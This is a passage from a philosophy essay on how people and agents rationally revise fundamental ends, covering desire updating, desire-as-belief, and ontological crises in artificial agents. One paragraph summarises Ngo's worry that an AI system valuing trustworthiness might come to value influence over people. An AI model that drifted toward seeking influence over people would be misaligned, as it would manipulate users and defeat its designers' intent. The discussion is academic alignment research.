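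This is a gain because anyone who accepts the postulates has to revise as if she had a ranking of comparisons, so the ranking isn't just one convenient device among many. But the theorems don't show that Helen had such a ranking in mind before she saw the film, or which comparison should rank higher. Haret and Wallner say they want to make the choice coherent, whatever it is. Callard could ask her question again about the ranking of comparisons.

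### How a stronger desire spreads

Rankings leave out how much Helen wants each thing. Richard Bradley has a rule for passing a change in the strength of one desire on to the others. It uses desirability, a number like utility that applies to anything that might be true, including "birds nest in my garden". Take a set of possibilities, exactly one of which will come true, and call each of them a. If V is desirability before the change, W is desirability after it and Q is the new probability, then for any other proposition b,

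W(b) = Σ Q(a given b) × [V(b and a) + W(a) − V(a)]

where the sum runs over the possibilities. Each combination of b and a gains or loses exactly as much as a has, and the rule then averages the combinations by how likely they are if b is true.

Helen's neighbour offers to cut down the hedge between their gardens, which would give her more light. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that birds will nest if the hedge stays and a 20 per cent chance if it goes. Before the film, the four combinations have these desirabilities:

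| | Birds nest | No birds nest |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge stays | 5 | 0 |
| Hedge goes | 10 | 5 |

Keeping the hedge is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, and losing it is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, so she wants it cut. The film then makes her care much more about the birds, which raises the desirability of their nesting by 10 but leaves her probabilities the same. Keeping the hedge is now worth 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 12, and losing it is worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8. She now wants to keep it, although she has learned nothing about hedges.

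So a change in a fundamental end can spread down the means-end hierarchy in an orderly way. The rule assumes that the film changed nothing else directly, so light is worth 5 to Helen whether or not birds nest, both before and after the film. If the film had also made her dislike looking out on a bare garden, she would have to apply the rule to a finer set of possibilities. Grüne-Yanoff objects that Bradley's rule doesn't guarantee the smallest change because Bradley, unlike Hansson, has no measure of how much a person's desires have changed overall.

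All these models take the first change as given, so they would apply to Helen in the same way if a hypnotist had made her love birds. They can show that she has failed to follow a change through, for instance if she now cares more about nests than light but still lets the neighbour cut the hedge. But they don't distinguish a rational revision from a change that was merely caused, because they can't show whether she had a reason to care more in the first place.

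### When a broader value absorbs narrower ones

Helen's final principle settled one conflict and also covered ferrets and biting dogs. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes a similar change in whole values, in which an agent learns to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to how physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo wants to explain how AI systems might acquire goals that nobody intended. For example, a system that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people. But he bases the idea on human examples, such as a person with many separate worries about harm to nature who becomes an environmentalist.

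When values conflict, the pressure towards simplicity competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, which means keeping the values and goals one already has. He thinks utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, because they give simplicity far more weight than conservatism. People can also move towards narrower values, as when someone who cared about friendship in general comes to care mostly about a few particular friends.

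Ngo's examples leave it unclear what happens to the old value. A woman who extends her concern from her family to strangers presumably still loves her family for its own sake. But Ngo also discusses moral foundations theory, which divides morality into five foundations, one of which is caring for others and avoiding harm. He thinks many Westerners have come to treat the other four as ways to prevent harm, because they are much less likely to condemn harmless violations, such as eating dead people who had consented to it. This evidence is also consistent with those Westerners never having valued the other four for their own sake.

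A better test is to follow one person and see what she does when the old value no longer serves the new one. Callard describes such a case in her conversation with Hanson. At school she loved books as physical objects and collected them. During college she realised that she valued the ideas in them rather than the objects themselves. Books are now a means to those ideas, so she throws each one away after reading it and buys another copy if she needs it again. Hanson says he used to pursue the usual markers of status and later came to care more about other kinds of success. Callard suspects he still wants the markers, but only for work that is actually good. If so, he has kept his old value but added a condition to it, and he would still miss recognition if he did excellent work and nobody noticed.

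Whether such a change is a rational revision depends on the reasons for adopting the broader value. Ngo points out that separate values often give no clear answer when they conflict, whereas a single broad value does. This is a practical reason to want a broader value. But many broad values would settle the same conflicts, and a person who wanted nothing would have none. People may also pursue a broad goal because it is useful, without valuing it for its own sake. A man who loves two friends may work for a stronger economy because it would benefit them, without coming to care about the economy itself.

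The comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks, because a simpler theory has to fit observations that stay the same whichever theory physicists adopt, while a simpler value has to fit only the person's other values, which she may be revising too. The case for the simpler value is stronger if it explains why the narrower values mattered to her. Callard's love of ideas explained what she had been getting from books, so she could part with the books without losing anything she still cared about. A utilitarian who comes to keep promises only when it increases welfare should ask whether welfare was all she had cared about in keeping them. If she had also cared about something else, her new value is simpler only because it leaves that out.

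## Whether believing something good can make one want it

Helen could conclude that her cat belongs indoors and still not want to keep it there. In other cases, a judgement about what is good seems to move someone by itself. In *Desire as belief*, David Lewis (1999) imagines a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. One is your old friend, who is sensible and fair-minded. The other is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote against your friend because you believe that hiring the better philosopher would be best, all things considered. Lewis's opponents, whom he calls anti-Humeans, say that your belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis, who sides with Hume, replies that you also wanted to hire the best candidate. This desire was "cold", since you took no pleasure in the prospect, but it could still move you.

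It is hard to see what could refute this reply, because Lewis is willing to use "desire" for every state that moves people, and admits that this may make Hume's view trivially true. Adrian Piper, in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, compares this to Humpty Dumpty's claim that he could use words as he liked. She also doubts the view Lewis attributes to his opponents, that nobody can believe something would be good without wanting it. A person can sincerely believe that a fairer distribution of wealth would be good and still want to keep her own unfair share.

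Such people may be irrational, however, so their example doesn't settle what reason requires. Suppose Martin finds bogs dull, but a friend's argument convinces him that it would be good in itself for the bog outside his village to survive, even if nobody ever visited it. If he is rational, must he now want it to survive for its own sake, or can the argument move him only by connecting with something he already wanted?

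### Reasons a person can reach

Bernard Williams gives the best-known argument for the second answer in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). He starts from a simple model, on which a person has a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of his desires, and then corrects it. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he is wrong. A person can also have a reason he doesn't know about because he is ignorant of some fact. What a person has reason to do therefore depends on where sound deliberation would lead him, starting from everything that already moves him, including loyalties, projects and dispositions to judge things good or bad, as well as ordinary desires.

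Williams thinks deliberation involves much more than finding means to an end. Like Wiggins, he includes working out what an end consists in, and he also includes imagination. A person may stop wanting what he has been hoping for once he pictures it in detail, or start wanting something new once he imagines it. Martin could therefore acquire a new end by deliberating, as long as he started from something that already moved him, such as a fondness for very old things.

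Williams contrasts this with the case of Owen Wingrave, the hero of a story by Henry James. Owen's male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insists that he join the army too, but he hates everything about military life. His family would say there was a reason for him to enlist even if no amount of deliberation from his own motives would lead him to do so.

Williams thinks Owen's family would be mistaken. If family honour is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did. But the reason was supposed to exist even while he had no wish to enlist, so only his coming to believe in it, and not its existence, could explain why he enlists. Once he believes that family honour is a reason to enlist, it already moves him, and he has a reason on Williams's own account. A rousing speech might cause him to believe this, but the family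 has to explain how he could reach the belief by thinking correctly, whatever he wanted before. Williams can't see how he could do that without an existing motive to reason from.

On this view, if none of Martin's motives would lead him to care about the bog, he has no reason to care about it. His friend can call him insensitive, or say that the world would be a nicer place if he cared, but calling him irrational would be a bluff. Williams adds that we seldom know that someone's motives are so limited. When a man denies any interest in his health and we still tell him that he has reason to take his medicine, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

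Williams also accepts that there is no sharp line between rational thought and conversion. If Martin walks across the bog at dawn, thinks about how long it has been there and comes home devoted to it, he may have reasoned from a sense of awe he already had, or he may have had a conversion. Williams thinks practical reasoning is this vague. But this vagueness makes his view hard to test, because almost any change of heart could count as reasoning from some motive the person already had.

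### Whether reasoning needs a desire to start from

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, makes the stricter claim that reasoning can change what someone desires only if a desire was among its premises. He offers this as a fact about human beings and thinks other possible minds might work differently. The claim is only about reasoning, so the man who lost his love of parties after reading a letter is not a counterexample. But if Martin reasons from "the bog is good" to wanting it to survive, he must already have wanted something relevant, such as for good things to survive.

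Sinhababu gives imagination a smaller role than Williams does, because he thinks that vivid images strengthen desires people already have. He takes an example from Hume, in which the Athenian leader Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greeks. Themistocles told the Athenians only that the plan would benefit them greatly, and explained the details to Aristides, whom they trusted. Aristides reported that the plan was advantageous but terribly unjust, and the Athenians voted against it. Hume's explanation is that they had heard only about "advantage", which gave them nothing to picture. If they had imagined themselves ruling the sea, they might have voted for the plan, but they would have been acting on a desire for advantage that they already had.

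Critics of the Humean theory have looked for people whose reasoning gives them a new desire that doesn't depend on an old one, and Sinhababu mentions such a case from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. A Humean can always reply that the old desire was hidden, just as Stigler and Becker can always suppose a hidden commodity. But Sinhababu says more than they do about how to recognise a desire. It directs a person's attention, and it gives her pleasure when what she wants becomes more likely and displeasure when it becomes less likely. If Martin had always wanted good things to survive, he should have felt some displeasure on hearing that one was about to disappear. If he had felt nothing at such news for years, and then an argument alone made him care, that would be evidence against Sinhababu's view.

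### What could support a fundamental end

If reasoning about ends always starts from a desire, that desire should itself be justified. Piper argues in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that Humeans can't justify it, since they hold that fundamental ends can't be rationally criticized. Having a desire isn't enough to justify it, because someone's most urgent desire might be to spend his evenings howling at the moon.

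The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested that people evaluate their desires using further desires about which ones to act on. The man who howls might wish he didn't want to, or be glad that he does. But Piper asks what gives this further desire its authority. If the answer is yet another desire, the same question arises about that one, and stopping at any point in the series looks arbitrary. Gary Watson proposed that judgements about what makes a life good and defensible come from reason, not appetite. Piper replies that calling a way of life defensible doesn't make it so, and the man could call howling defensible too. She concludes that people need a standard that doesn't depend on any of their desires.

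Tom found a good reason to change his idea of fatherhood by comparing it with other things he cared about, so Piper may be asking for too much. But the comparison helped Tom only because he cared about those other things, and Piper asks what Tom could say to someone who didn't.

Christine Korsgaard argues in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) that Williams hasn't ruled out the kind of standard that Piper wants. She thinks that doubts about whether reason's conclusions can move people always rest on doubts about whether reason can establish which ends people should have. Suppose someone found a sound argument that every rational person must care about living things. Rational people can respond to sound arguments, so this argument could move them, whatever else they wanted. To deny this, Williams must first show that no such argument exists.

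She also points out that people sometimes ignore even obvious reasons. Someone who is furious or grieving may not take a simple step that he knows would get him what he wants, but we don't conclude that he had no reason to take it. Likewise, if Martin was unmoved by a sound argument about living things, the fault could be his. But Korsgaard's point doesn't show that there is such an argument, and a sceptic who has never heard a convincing one can reasonably go on doubting it.

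Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), tries to show that a belief about what is desirable can rationally require a desire. He wants to reconcile three claims that seem to conflict: moral judgements are beliefs, they motivate the people who make them, and beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. Overton (1996), reviewing a later paper of Smith's, reports Smith's view that an act is desirable for someone when she would want to do it if she were fully rational. So when Martin becomes convinced that saving the bog is desirable, he comes to believe that he would want to save it if he were fully rational. If he still doesn't want to, his attitudes don't fit together, like those of a juror who believes that any rational person with her evidence would think the defendant guilty, but doesn't think so herself.

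Overton distinguishes two ways of consulting one's rational self. Martin could ask what his rational self would do, or what that self would advise the real Martin to do. A fully rational Martin might go to the council meeting and argue calmly for the bog. But if the real Martin always loses his temper at meetings, his rational self might advise him to stay at home and write a letter. Advice seems the better model, since it takes his faults into account.

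A Humean might say that Martin's new desire comes from an earlier desire to be coherent. But the juror can conclude that the defendant is guilty without such a desire, by responding to her evidence as rational people do. Smith can say that Martin's step from belief to desire is similar, though Sinhababu would deny that human reasoning works that way. Both could be right if reason requires a step that people can't take by reasoning alone.

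Martin could also become coherent by giving up his belief that he would want to save the bog if he were rational. If the belief is well supported, dropping it would be as bad as the juror ignoring her evidence, so we need to know what could support it. If the rational Martin is just Martin with more facts and a better imagination, the belief is about where his present motives lead, and his new desire still depends on an earlier motive. Smith thinks that fully rational people would all want the same things for a given situation, whatever they want now. What Martin would want if he were rational would then not depend on his present motives, but this is a large claim about what reason can establish, and Smith has to argue for it. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejects an earlier step, the assumption that what we have reason to do is what we would want to do if we were fully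 rational.

### Lewis's theorem

Lewis tried to settle a more exact version of the question with mathematics. He stated the result in 1988 and gave a simpler proof in 1996. His target was the desire-as-belief thesis, which says that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Let A be "the bog survives" and G be "it would be good if the bog survived". If V measures how much Martin wants something, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P measures how strongly he believes it, then the thesis says

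V(A) = P(G)

If Martin is 50 per cent sure that the bog's survival would be good, he wants it to survive with a strength of 0.5.

Lewis adds an assumption called invariance. It says that learning that the bog will survive doesn't change how desirable Martin finds its survival. Suppose he does learn this. His belief in G becomes P(G given A), so by the thesis this is now the strength of his desire. By invariance, the strength hasn't changed. Therefore

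P(G given A) = P(G)

A and G must therefore be independent, so learning whether the bog survives must give Martin no information about whether its survival is good. They may be independent at first, but Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) explain in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* how further learning can change that. Suppose Martin considers all four combinations of A and G being true or false equally likely. An ecologist who knows both answers tells him only that at least one of A and G is true, which rules out the case where both are false.

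| Case | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The bog survives, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The bog survives, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The bog disappears, but its survival would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The bog disappears, and its survival would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the hint, P(G) is 1/2. P(G given A), which counts only the two cases in which the bog survives, is also 1/2. After the hint, G is true in two of the three remaining cases, so P(G) is 2/3, but P(G given A) is still 1/2. The thesis implies that Martin's desire for the bog to survive now has a strength of 2/3. If he then hears that it will survive, the thesis implies that the strength falls to 1/2, while invariance implies that it stays at 2/3.

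More ordinary news has the same effect, such as a promise by the council to save the bog if its survival would be good. The promise rules out the third case instead of the fourth, so P(G) falls to 1/3 while P(G given A) is still 1/2. A rational person has to be able to take in such news, so Lewis concludes that the thesis is false. A looser thesis, on which desire only has to stay close to belief, would also fail because the two probabilities can move far apart, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief*.

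### Changing the link between desire and belief

The simplest reply is to change the formula. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposes that the strength of a desire should match a conditional belief:

V(A) = P(G given A)

This is the probability that the bog's survival is good, supposing that it survives. In the example it stays at 1/2 before the ecologist's hint, after it, and when Martin learns that the bog will survive, so the contradiction disappears. The formula is also sensible, because someone deciding how much to want something should ask what it would be like if it happened.

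But the conditional version brings back the pattern of the diner and the sushi. Its formula assigns a value of 1 to "the bog survives, and this is good" and 0 to "the bog survives, and this is not good". Nothing Martin learns changes these values, so when his friend's argument convinces him, only his probabilities change. The formula is compatible with both a Humean and an anti-Humean reading. A Humean can say that Martin has always wanted good things to happen and has now found out that the bog's survival is one of them, so his wish to save it is a derived goal. An anti-Humean can answer that the two values describe what it is to be rational, and that Martin needs no separate desire for the good.

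Another fault in Lewis's thesis is that it uses one number both for how sure a person is that something is good and for how good she thinks it is. In an example from Bradley and Stefánsson, two of your friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat. You are about 95 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good, and equally sure about Bob. You want to save both about twice as much as you want to save either one. The thesis then requires you to be 190 per cent sure that saving both would be good, which is impossible. By the same reasoning, if six friends fell in, you could be at most about 17 per cent sure that saving any one of them would be good.

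Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this by letting goodness come in degrees. He thinks that a rational person wants something as much as she expects it to be good:

V(A) = Σ i × P(A is good to degree i)

If Martin thinks the bog's survival is equally likely to have a value of 4 or 10, he should want it with a strength of 7. Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this formula, and that it is consistent with decision theory. Nissan-Rozen (2015) disputes this in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, and proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all be true only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson think the thesis is consistent as long as the content of claims about value isn't fixed.

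### What counts as good, and what learning does to it

Hájek and Pettit use a similar idea. Lewis assumes that "it would be good if the bog survived" expresses the same claim whatever Martin's state of mind, but on some theories it doesn't. For example, if "this is good" means roughly "I approve of this", the claim Martin makes with these words changes when his attitudes change, so the two sides of the thesis can stay equal. Lewis was aware of this reply but thought it too easy, because the claims would no longer be about what is objectively good.

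It also seems to make disagreement impossible. If Martin calls the bog good and his neighbour denies it, each is only describing himself. Hájek and Pettit answer that people may assume their minds work alike, so when their attitudes differ, they suspect that one of them has gone wrong and have something to discuss. But this escape doesn't help someone who wants to show that beliefs can produce new ends. If Martin's belief that the bog is good is just the belief that he approves of it, he can't come to approve of it by first discovering that it is good.

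Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the original thesis but limit what it applies to. They separate plain facts, such as whether the bog survives, from truths about value, such as whether its survival is good. Suppose Martin thinks the two are independent, so he finds the probability of any combination by multiplying their probabilities. If he learns only plain facts, his belief that the bog's survival is good stays at 1/2, and so does his desire for it. The ecologist's hint caused trouble because it was about both the facts and their value.

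This makes the thesis consistent for people whose beliefs about value don't depend on the facts, but many people's do. If Martin heard that the bog was home to a moth found nowhere else, he might well become surer that its survival would be good. Bradley and List think that where facts and values are linked this way, we should expect a person's evaluation of something to change when she learns that it is true, so we have no reason to insist on invariance.

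Lewis defended invariance by imagining possibilities described so completely that the description includes what is good. Suppose that pain were the only good thing and that everyone was about to be in agony forever. Lewis says he would have to call this outcome good, although he is certain that pain isn't good, because pain is good in the possibility described. New beliefs could change how likely he thought the possibility was, but not its value. Bradley and List reply that a person may also have preferences about which standards of value are the true ones. A decathlete who is slow but jumps well would prefer a world in which jumping counts for more. If he learned that he was going to run well, he might prefer one in which running counts for more.

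Bradley and Stefánsson object to invariance for a different reason. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which usually measures how desirable something is by how welcome the news of it would be. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day is not much pleased to hear that she will. Once Martin is sure that the bog will survive, hearing that it will would not please him at all, however much he wanted it to survive before. So invariance is false in the theory that Lewis used.

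This is correct for news, but it depends on resetting the scale so that whatever a person already knows has the same neutral value. Martin could instead average the utilities of all the ways the bog might survive, weighting each by how likely it would be if the bog did survive. Learning that the bog will survive changes neither the utilities nor the weights, so invariance holds on this measure, which again threatens the original thesis. Bradley and Stefánsson mention that one could drop the fixed neutral point, but they think the standard reading is the natural one.

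### What the theorem leaves open

Lewis's result applies to perfectly rational people with exact degrees of belief. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, prove a stronger version but think anti-Humeans may be able to escape it by saying that it applies only to such idealised people. Smith's argument requires only that Martin have some desire to save the bog if he believes that he would want to save it if he were fully rational. The strength of that desire doesn't have to match his degree of belief exactly.

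A Humean could also have accepted the thesis if it had turned out to be true. Bradley and Stefánsson quote Smith's remark that Humeans can accept that reason requires certain beliefs and desires to go together, as long as they hold that the two are separate states and that a person can have one without the other. So the theorem can't settle every dispute between Hume and his opponents.

A formula that matches desire with belief also doesn't determine which of the two should change, just as consistency alone didn't determine what Helen should give up. Martin could restore the match by starting to care about the bog or by persuading himself that its survival isn't good after all. To tell whether he has revised an end rationally, we would have to look at his grounds for the belief, which the formula leaves out.

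Finally, even if the argument makes Martin want to save the bog, he may not have a new fundamental end. He may want to save it only because it is good, and be just as happy to save another bog he judges equally good. But the argument may also lead him to start visiting the bog, and he may then come to care about this one in particular, as Allport's student came to care about a subject he had chosen because the class met at a convenient time.

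## What happens to an end when its object turns out not to exist

The bog Martin cared about was real. The two believers mentioned earlier, whom we can call Clara and Simon, both think that God commands people to help the poor, and each gives away a tenth of every wage. Clara wants to do good, and she obeys God because she trusts him to know what is good. Simon's aim is to obey God, and he does good for that reason. Then both become convinced that God doesn't exist.

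Clara used to find out what was good by asking what God commanded. Now she has to find out some other way, perhaps by asking poor people what they need. Like the diner who heard about the old fish, she has changed a belief about means and kept her end, and she may well go on giving away the same tenth.

Simon was giving in order to obey God, and he no longer believes there is a God to obey. The woman who couldn't get chocolate at the supermarket could order a chocolate pizza, but Simon can't look for another way to obey God. He wanted obedience for its own sake, so he has no higher end he can use to work out what to want instead. The means-end hierarchy gives him a reason to drop every goal that rested on obedience, but no way to choose new ones.

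An orphan can go on wanting parents, and Simon can go on wishing there were a God to obey, although Hume expected a passion to disappear once a person learned that its object didn't exist. In that case Simon's end is the same as before, and he has learned that nothing will satisfy it. Suppose obeying God has a utility of 10 for him and spending the money on his own comfort has a utility of 1. When he was 99 per cent sure that God existed, giving had an expected utility of 9.9, so he gave. Now he puts the probability at one in a thousand, so giving has an expected utility of 0.01 and he keeps the money. He hasn't gained a new end, because comfort always mattered to him a little.

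If obedience to God had been his only end, keeping the money would be worth nothing to him and giving it would still be worth 0.01. He would go on giving as before, even though he hardly believes in God. He would lose his reason to prefer one option to another only if the probability that God exists fell to zero, because all his options would then be worth the same.

Hardly anyone is that single-minded. People who lose their faith usually still love their children and dislike the cold, so they have plenty to act on. But some believers think everything else is good only because of God. Kahane's *If Nothing Matters* describes people struck by a vision of a universe without value, in which even the greatest achievements seem worthless. He says such feelings are most acute in the modern era, with the rise of natural science and the decline of religious belief. Simon might feel this way too. But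 learning that God doesn't exist supports his conclusion that nothing matters only if nothing else could make things good. He can now question whether that was ever true.

### Translating an end into a new model

An entry on the discussion forum LessWrong gives loss of faith as a clear human example of an "ontological crisis". An ontology here is the set of things and categories in a person's model of the world. When the model changes, goals that depended on it may become obsolete or stop making sense, and the person has to rebuild them.

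The term "ontological crisis" comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which is about how an artificial agent could keep its ends when it replaces its model of the world. The agent has a utility function, which gives a number to each state of the world in its model. Suppose its end is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its model comes from classical physics, where temperature depends on how atoms move. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it no longer has a clear way to apply its utility function.

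We could avoid the problem by giving the agent ends that concern only what it senses, since its sensors stay the same. A believer who wanted only the feeling of God's presence, for example, could have it whether or not God existed. De Blanc rejects this solution for machines because their builders want them to change the world, and a signal is only a proxy for those changes. Simon would reject it too, since he wanted to obey God and not merely to feel obedient.

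De Blanc tries to translate the states of the agent's new model into states of its old one. He uses simple models with a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensation that depends on the new state. All of this can involve chance.

The translation, φ, assigns each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state. The utility of a new state is then an average of the old utilities:

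U(new state) = Σ φ(old state given new state) × U(old state)

where the sum runs over the old states.

De Blanc wants φ, the map between the two models' states, to depend only on the models' structure and not on the names of their states. If the models are identical except for those names (isomorphic), φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to such a match. He expects the two models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

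To measure how good a translation is, he adds a second one that runs from the old model to the new. Call it ψ. We can start in a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translating a state shouldn't change what the agent expects to sense there. If T is the table of probabilities for moving between states after some action, A is the table of probabilities for sensations, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models, the conditions are

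ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and φT₁ψ ≈ T₀ for every action

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀

The second line follows his verbal explanation, which doesn't match the formula printed in the paper. He measures each error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when a prediction gives exactly the right probabilities and infinite when it gives zero probability to something that can happen. The best pair of translations is the one with the smallest total error.

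### The corridor

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, but stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so cell 4 has a utility of 1 and the others 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A computer program started from random translations and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs gave this result, leaving out negligible probabilities:

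| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) | 0.503 × 0 + 0.496 × 0 = 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The translation isn't perfect, because four cells can't exactly represent five. Suppose the agent moves left from new cell 5, which really puts it in new cell 4. New cell 5 matches old cell 4, and moving left from there leads to old cell 3. The program's ψ translates old cell 3 into new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and into new cell 3 with probability 0.283.

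De Blanc also considers whether the agent should stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than expected, though he finds this a bit of a stretch. It would require new cell 4 to match old cell 4. His criterion rules out this match because the agent would be certain to see the right end from old cell 4 and certain not to see it from new cell 4, which makes the error infinite.

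### What makes one translation right

In the old model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" describe the same cell, so an agent that wanted the first and one that wanted the second would have had identical utility functions. In the longer corridor they should go to different cells, but de Blanc's method sends both to cell 5, because it compares the structure of the models without taking into account what each agent liked about cell 4. A translation can therefore match the two models as well as possible and still get an end wrong. As Tom found with Ruth's swimming, a discovery can separate two things that a person had always wanted together, without showing which of them mattered.

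The method works less well for the believers. Suppose their old model has only two states, one where they give and obey God and one where they keep the money and disobey him. The new model has only giving and keeping. They expect to see the same things as before, so the best translation matches giving in the new model with giving and obeying in the old one. Clara's utility for doing good carries over to giving, as it should. But Simon's utility for obeying God carries over to giving too, so he would still value giving even though there is no God to obey.

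A translation of this kind has to match every new state with some old state or mixture of old states. Simon can't use it to learn that what he wanted is missing unless his old model already included a world without God. Even then, if such a world would have looked the same to him as a world with God, he can't choose between them by matching predictions.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, says it would take too much computation for large models, and suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values. The mathematics blogger srconstantin (2015), in *What's a good ontology?*, calls De Blanc's paper a preliminary attempt and thinks much work remains to determine when a model's answers should stay the same after its categories change.

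Some cases need hardly any theory. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, a mathematician, says that a car painted a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that it can be really unclear what to do when the ontology changes drastically. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on the subject for usually picking examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The corridor is one of these examples, so a method's success there is weak evidence that it works in general.

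### Whether care for people survived the discovery of atoms

Many people once believed that a person was an immortal soul, and their descendants went on caring about one another after learning that people are made of atoms. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* turns this into the principle that discovering what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value. For example, someone who values subjective experience should go on valuing it after learning that people have parts.

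De Blanc's criterion gives the same result, because the atomic model leaves nearly all our everyday predictions about people unchanged. People still laugh at jokes and cry out when they burn their hands. But the survival of care for people is better explained by what most people cared about, which was pain, laughter and company. None of these depended on what a person was made of. A man who cared about his neighbours only because they had immortal souls would have lost his reason to care, even though his neighbours behaved as before.

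The history is also weaker evidence than it seems that values survive such discoveries. The people who believed in souls and the people who believe in atoms mostly lived at different times, so the later ones may have inherited the word "person" and attached their own values to it. To show that a value survived, we would need someone who held it both before and after the discovery.

Religious values are harder to preserve. A mother who learns that her son consists of atoms still has a son, but once Simon stops believing in God, he has nobody left to obey. He may also have valued other things because of his faith. For example, he may have thought that keeping a promise was good only because God commanded it.

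Someone who thinks values survive could say that Simon must really have wanted something religion gave him, such as a sense of purpose or the company of other believers. This may be true, and we can partly test it. If he joins a choir, finds the same company there and no longer misses God, the company was probably what he wanted. But if they insist in advance that whatever fails to survive was never a fundamental end, no case could count against their claim.

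### Wei Dai's doubts about people

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2012) doubts that losing faith is much of an ontological crisis. He argues that a model with gods, oneself, other people and lifeless matter isn't very different from the same model without the gods, and that one can treat the second as a case of the first with zero gods.

His own example is a robot that collects spare change around the house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture, people and pets, and its utility function assigns value based on those objects. Then a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input, and the new model supplies only particles, so the robot crashes.

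One commenter on Dai's post thinks Dai has it backwards, and that it is far harder to cope with learning that something isn't real than with learning that it isn't fundamental. I think Dai and the commenter are describing different difficulties. Simon knows exactly what he wanted and can see that it doesn't exist, so he has to decide what to pursue now. The coins are still under the sofa, but the robot can't tell whether what it wanted exists.

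Dai thinks people are more like the robot than they realise. In everyday life we divide the world into ourselves, other people and lifeless matter, and we treat pain almost as if it were a label attached to a person, but physics contains no such labels. A selfish man only has to favour whatever is labelled as himself in his everyday model. If his model contained only particles, he would first need a detailed description of which particles he was.

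Dai says people don't crash because they keep their old model and their old ends, and consult physics when they need it. An engineer can calculate the forces on a bridge and later comfort her crying daughter without asking which movements of particles count as sadness. He calls this rather clever, but doubts it would work in a future where people could copy or merge their minds.

Another commenter gives equality as an example of a value that copying would unsettle. Today, "one vote for each mind" and "one vote for each person who was born" give the same result. But if a man in a town of 100 voters made 100 copies of himself, he and his copies would hold 101 of the 200 votes under the first rule and only one of 100 under the second. A citizen who had always supported equal votes might have no idea which rule she had meant. This is the same problem as in the corridor example, except that there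 is no wall to make one answer look obvious.

One reply to Dai is that our ends have always applied to the physical world. The world produces a person's picture of it, and she judges what is in that picture, so the picture connects her judgement to the physical world. This explains why learning some physics needn't upset anyone's ends. It helps less with the copied voter, because her picture of the world includes no settled way to count copies, and she has to decide on one before she can judge.

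Dai thinks these problems may have no solution. Many people would reject an arbitrary translation of their values, but evolution put our models together piecemeal, so there may be no principled one. A commenter objects that there are too many solutions, since countless translations would have the robot keep collecting change in the house it was built for. Both could be right if an end has many possible translations and a person has no good reason to choose any of them.

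### Keeping the old model on purpose

An agent might also avoid the problem by never replacing its model. If all its thoughts and ends use the terms of one model, it has to describe every new observation in those terms. An agent that could think only about small solid balls would explain quantum experiments with increasingly strange arrangements of balls, or become confused. Its utility function would always apply, though perhaps no longer to the things its designers had in mind.

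The agent in the corridor could do this too. It expects to cross four cells in three steps, and finds that it takes four. It might decide that the corridor has four cells after all and that its feet sometimes slip. But even if it chooses the slip rate that fits best, one step in four, the chance that a crossing takes exactly four steps is

3 × 1/4 × (3/4)³ ≈ 0.32

The chance of this happening ten times in a row is about one in 100,000, whereas under the five-cell model it is certain. The agent could improve its explanation by assuming that exactly one step fails in every crossing. It would then have to track whether the failed step had happened yet, which amounts to counting a fifth cell.

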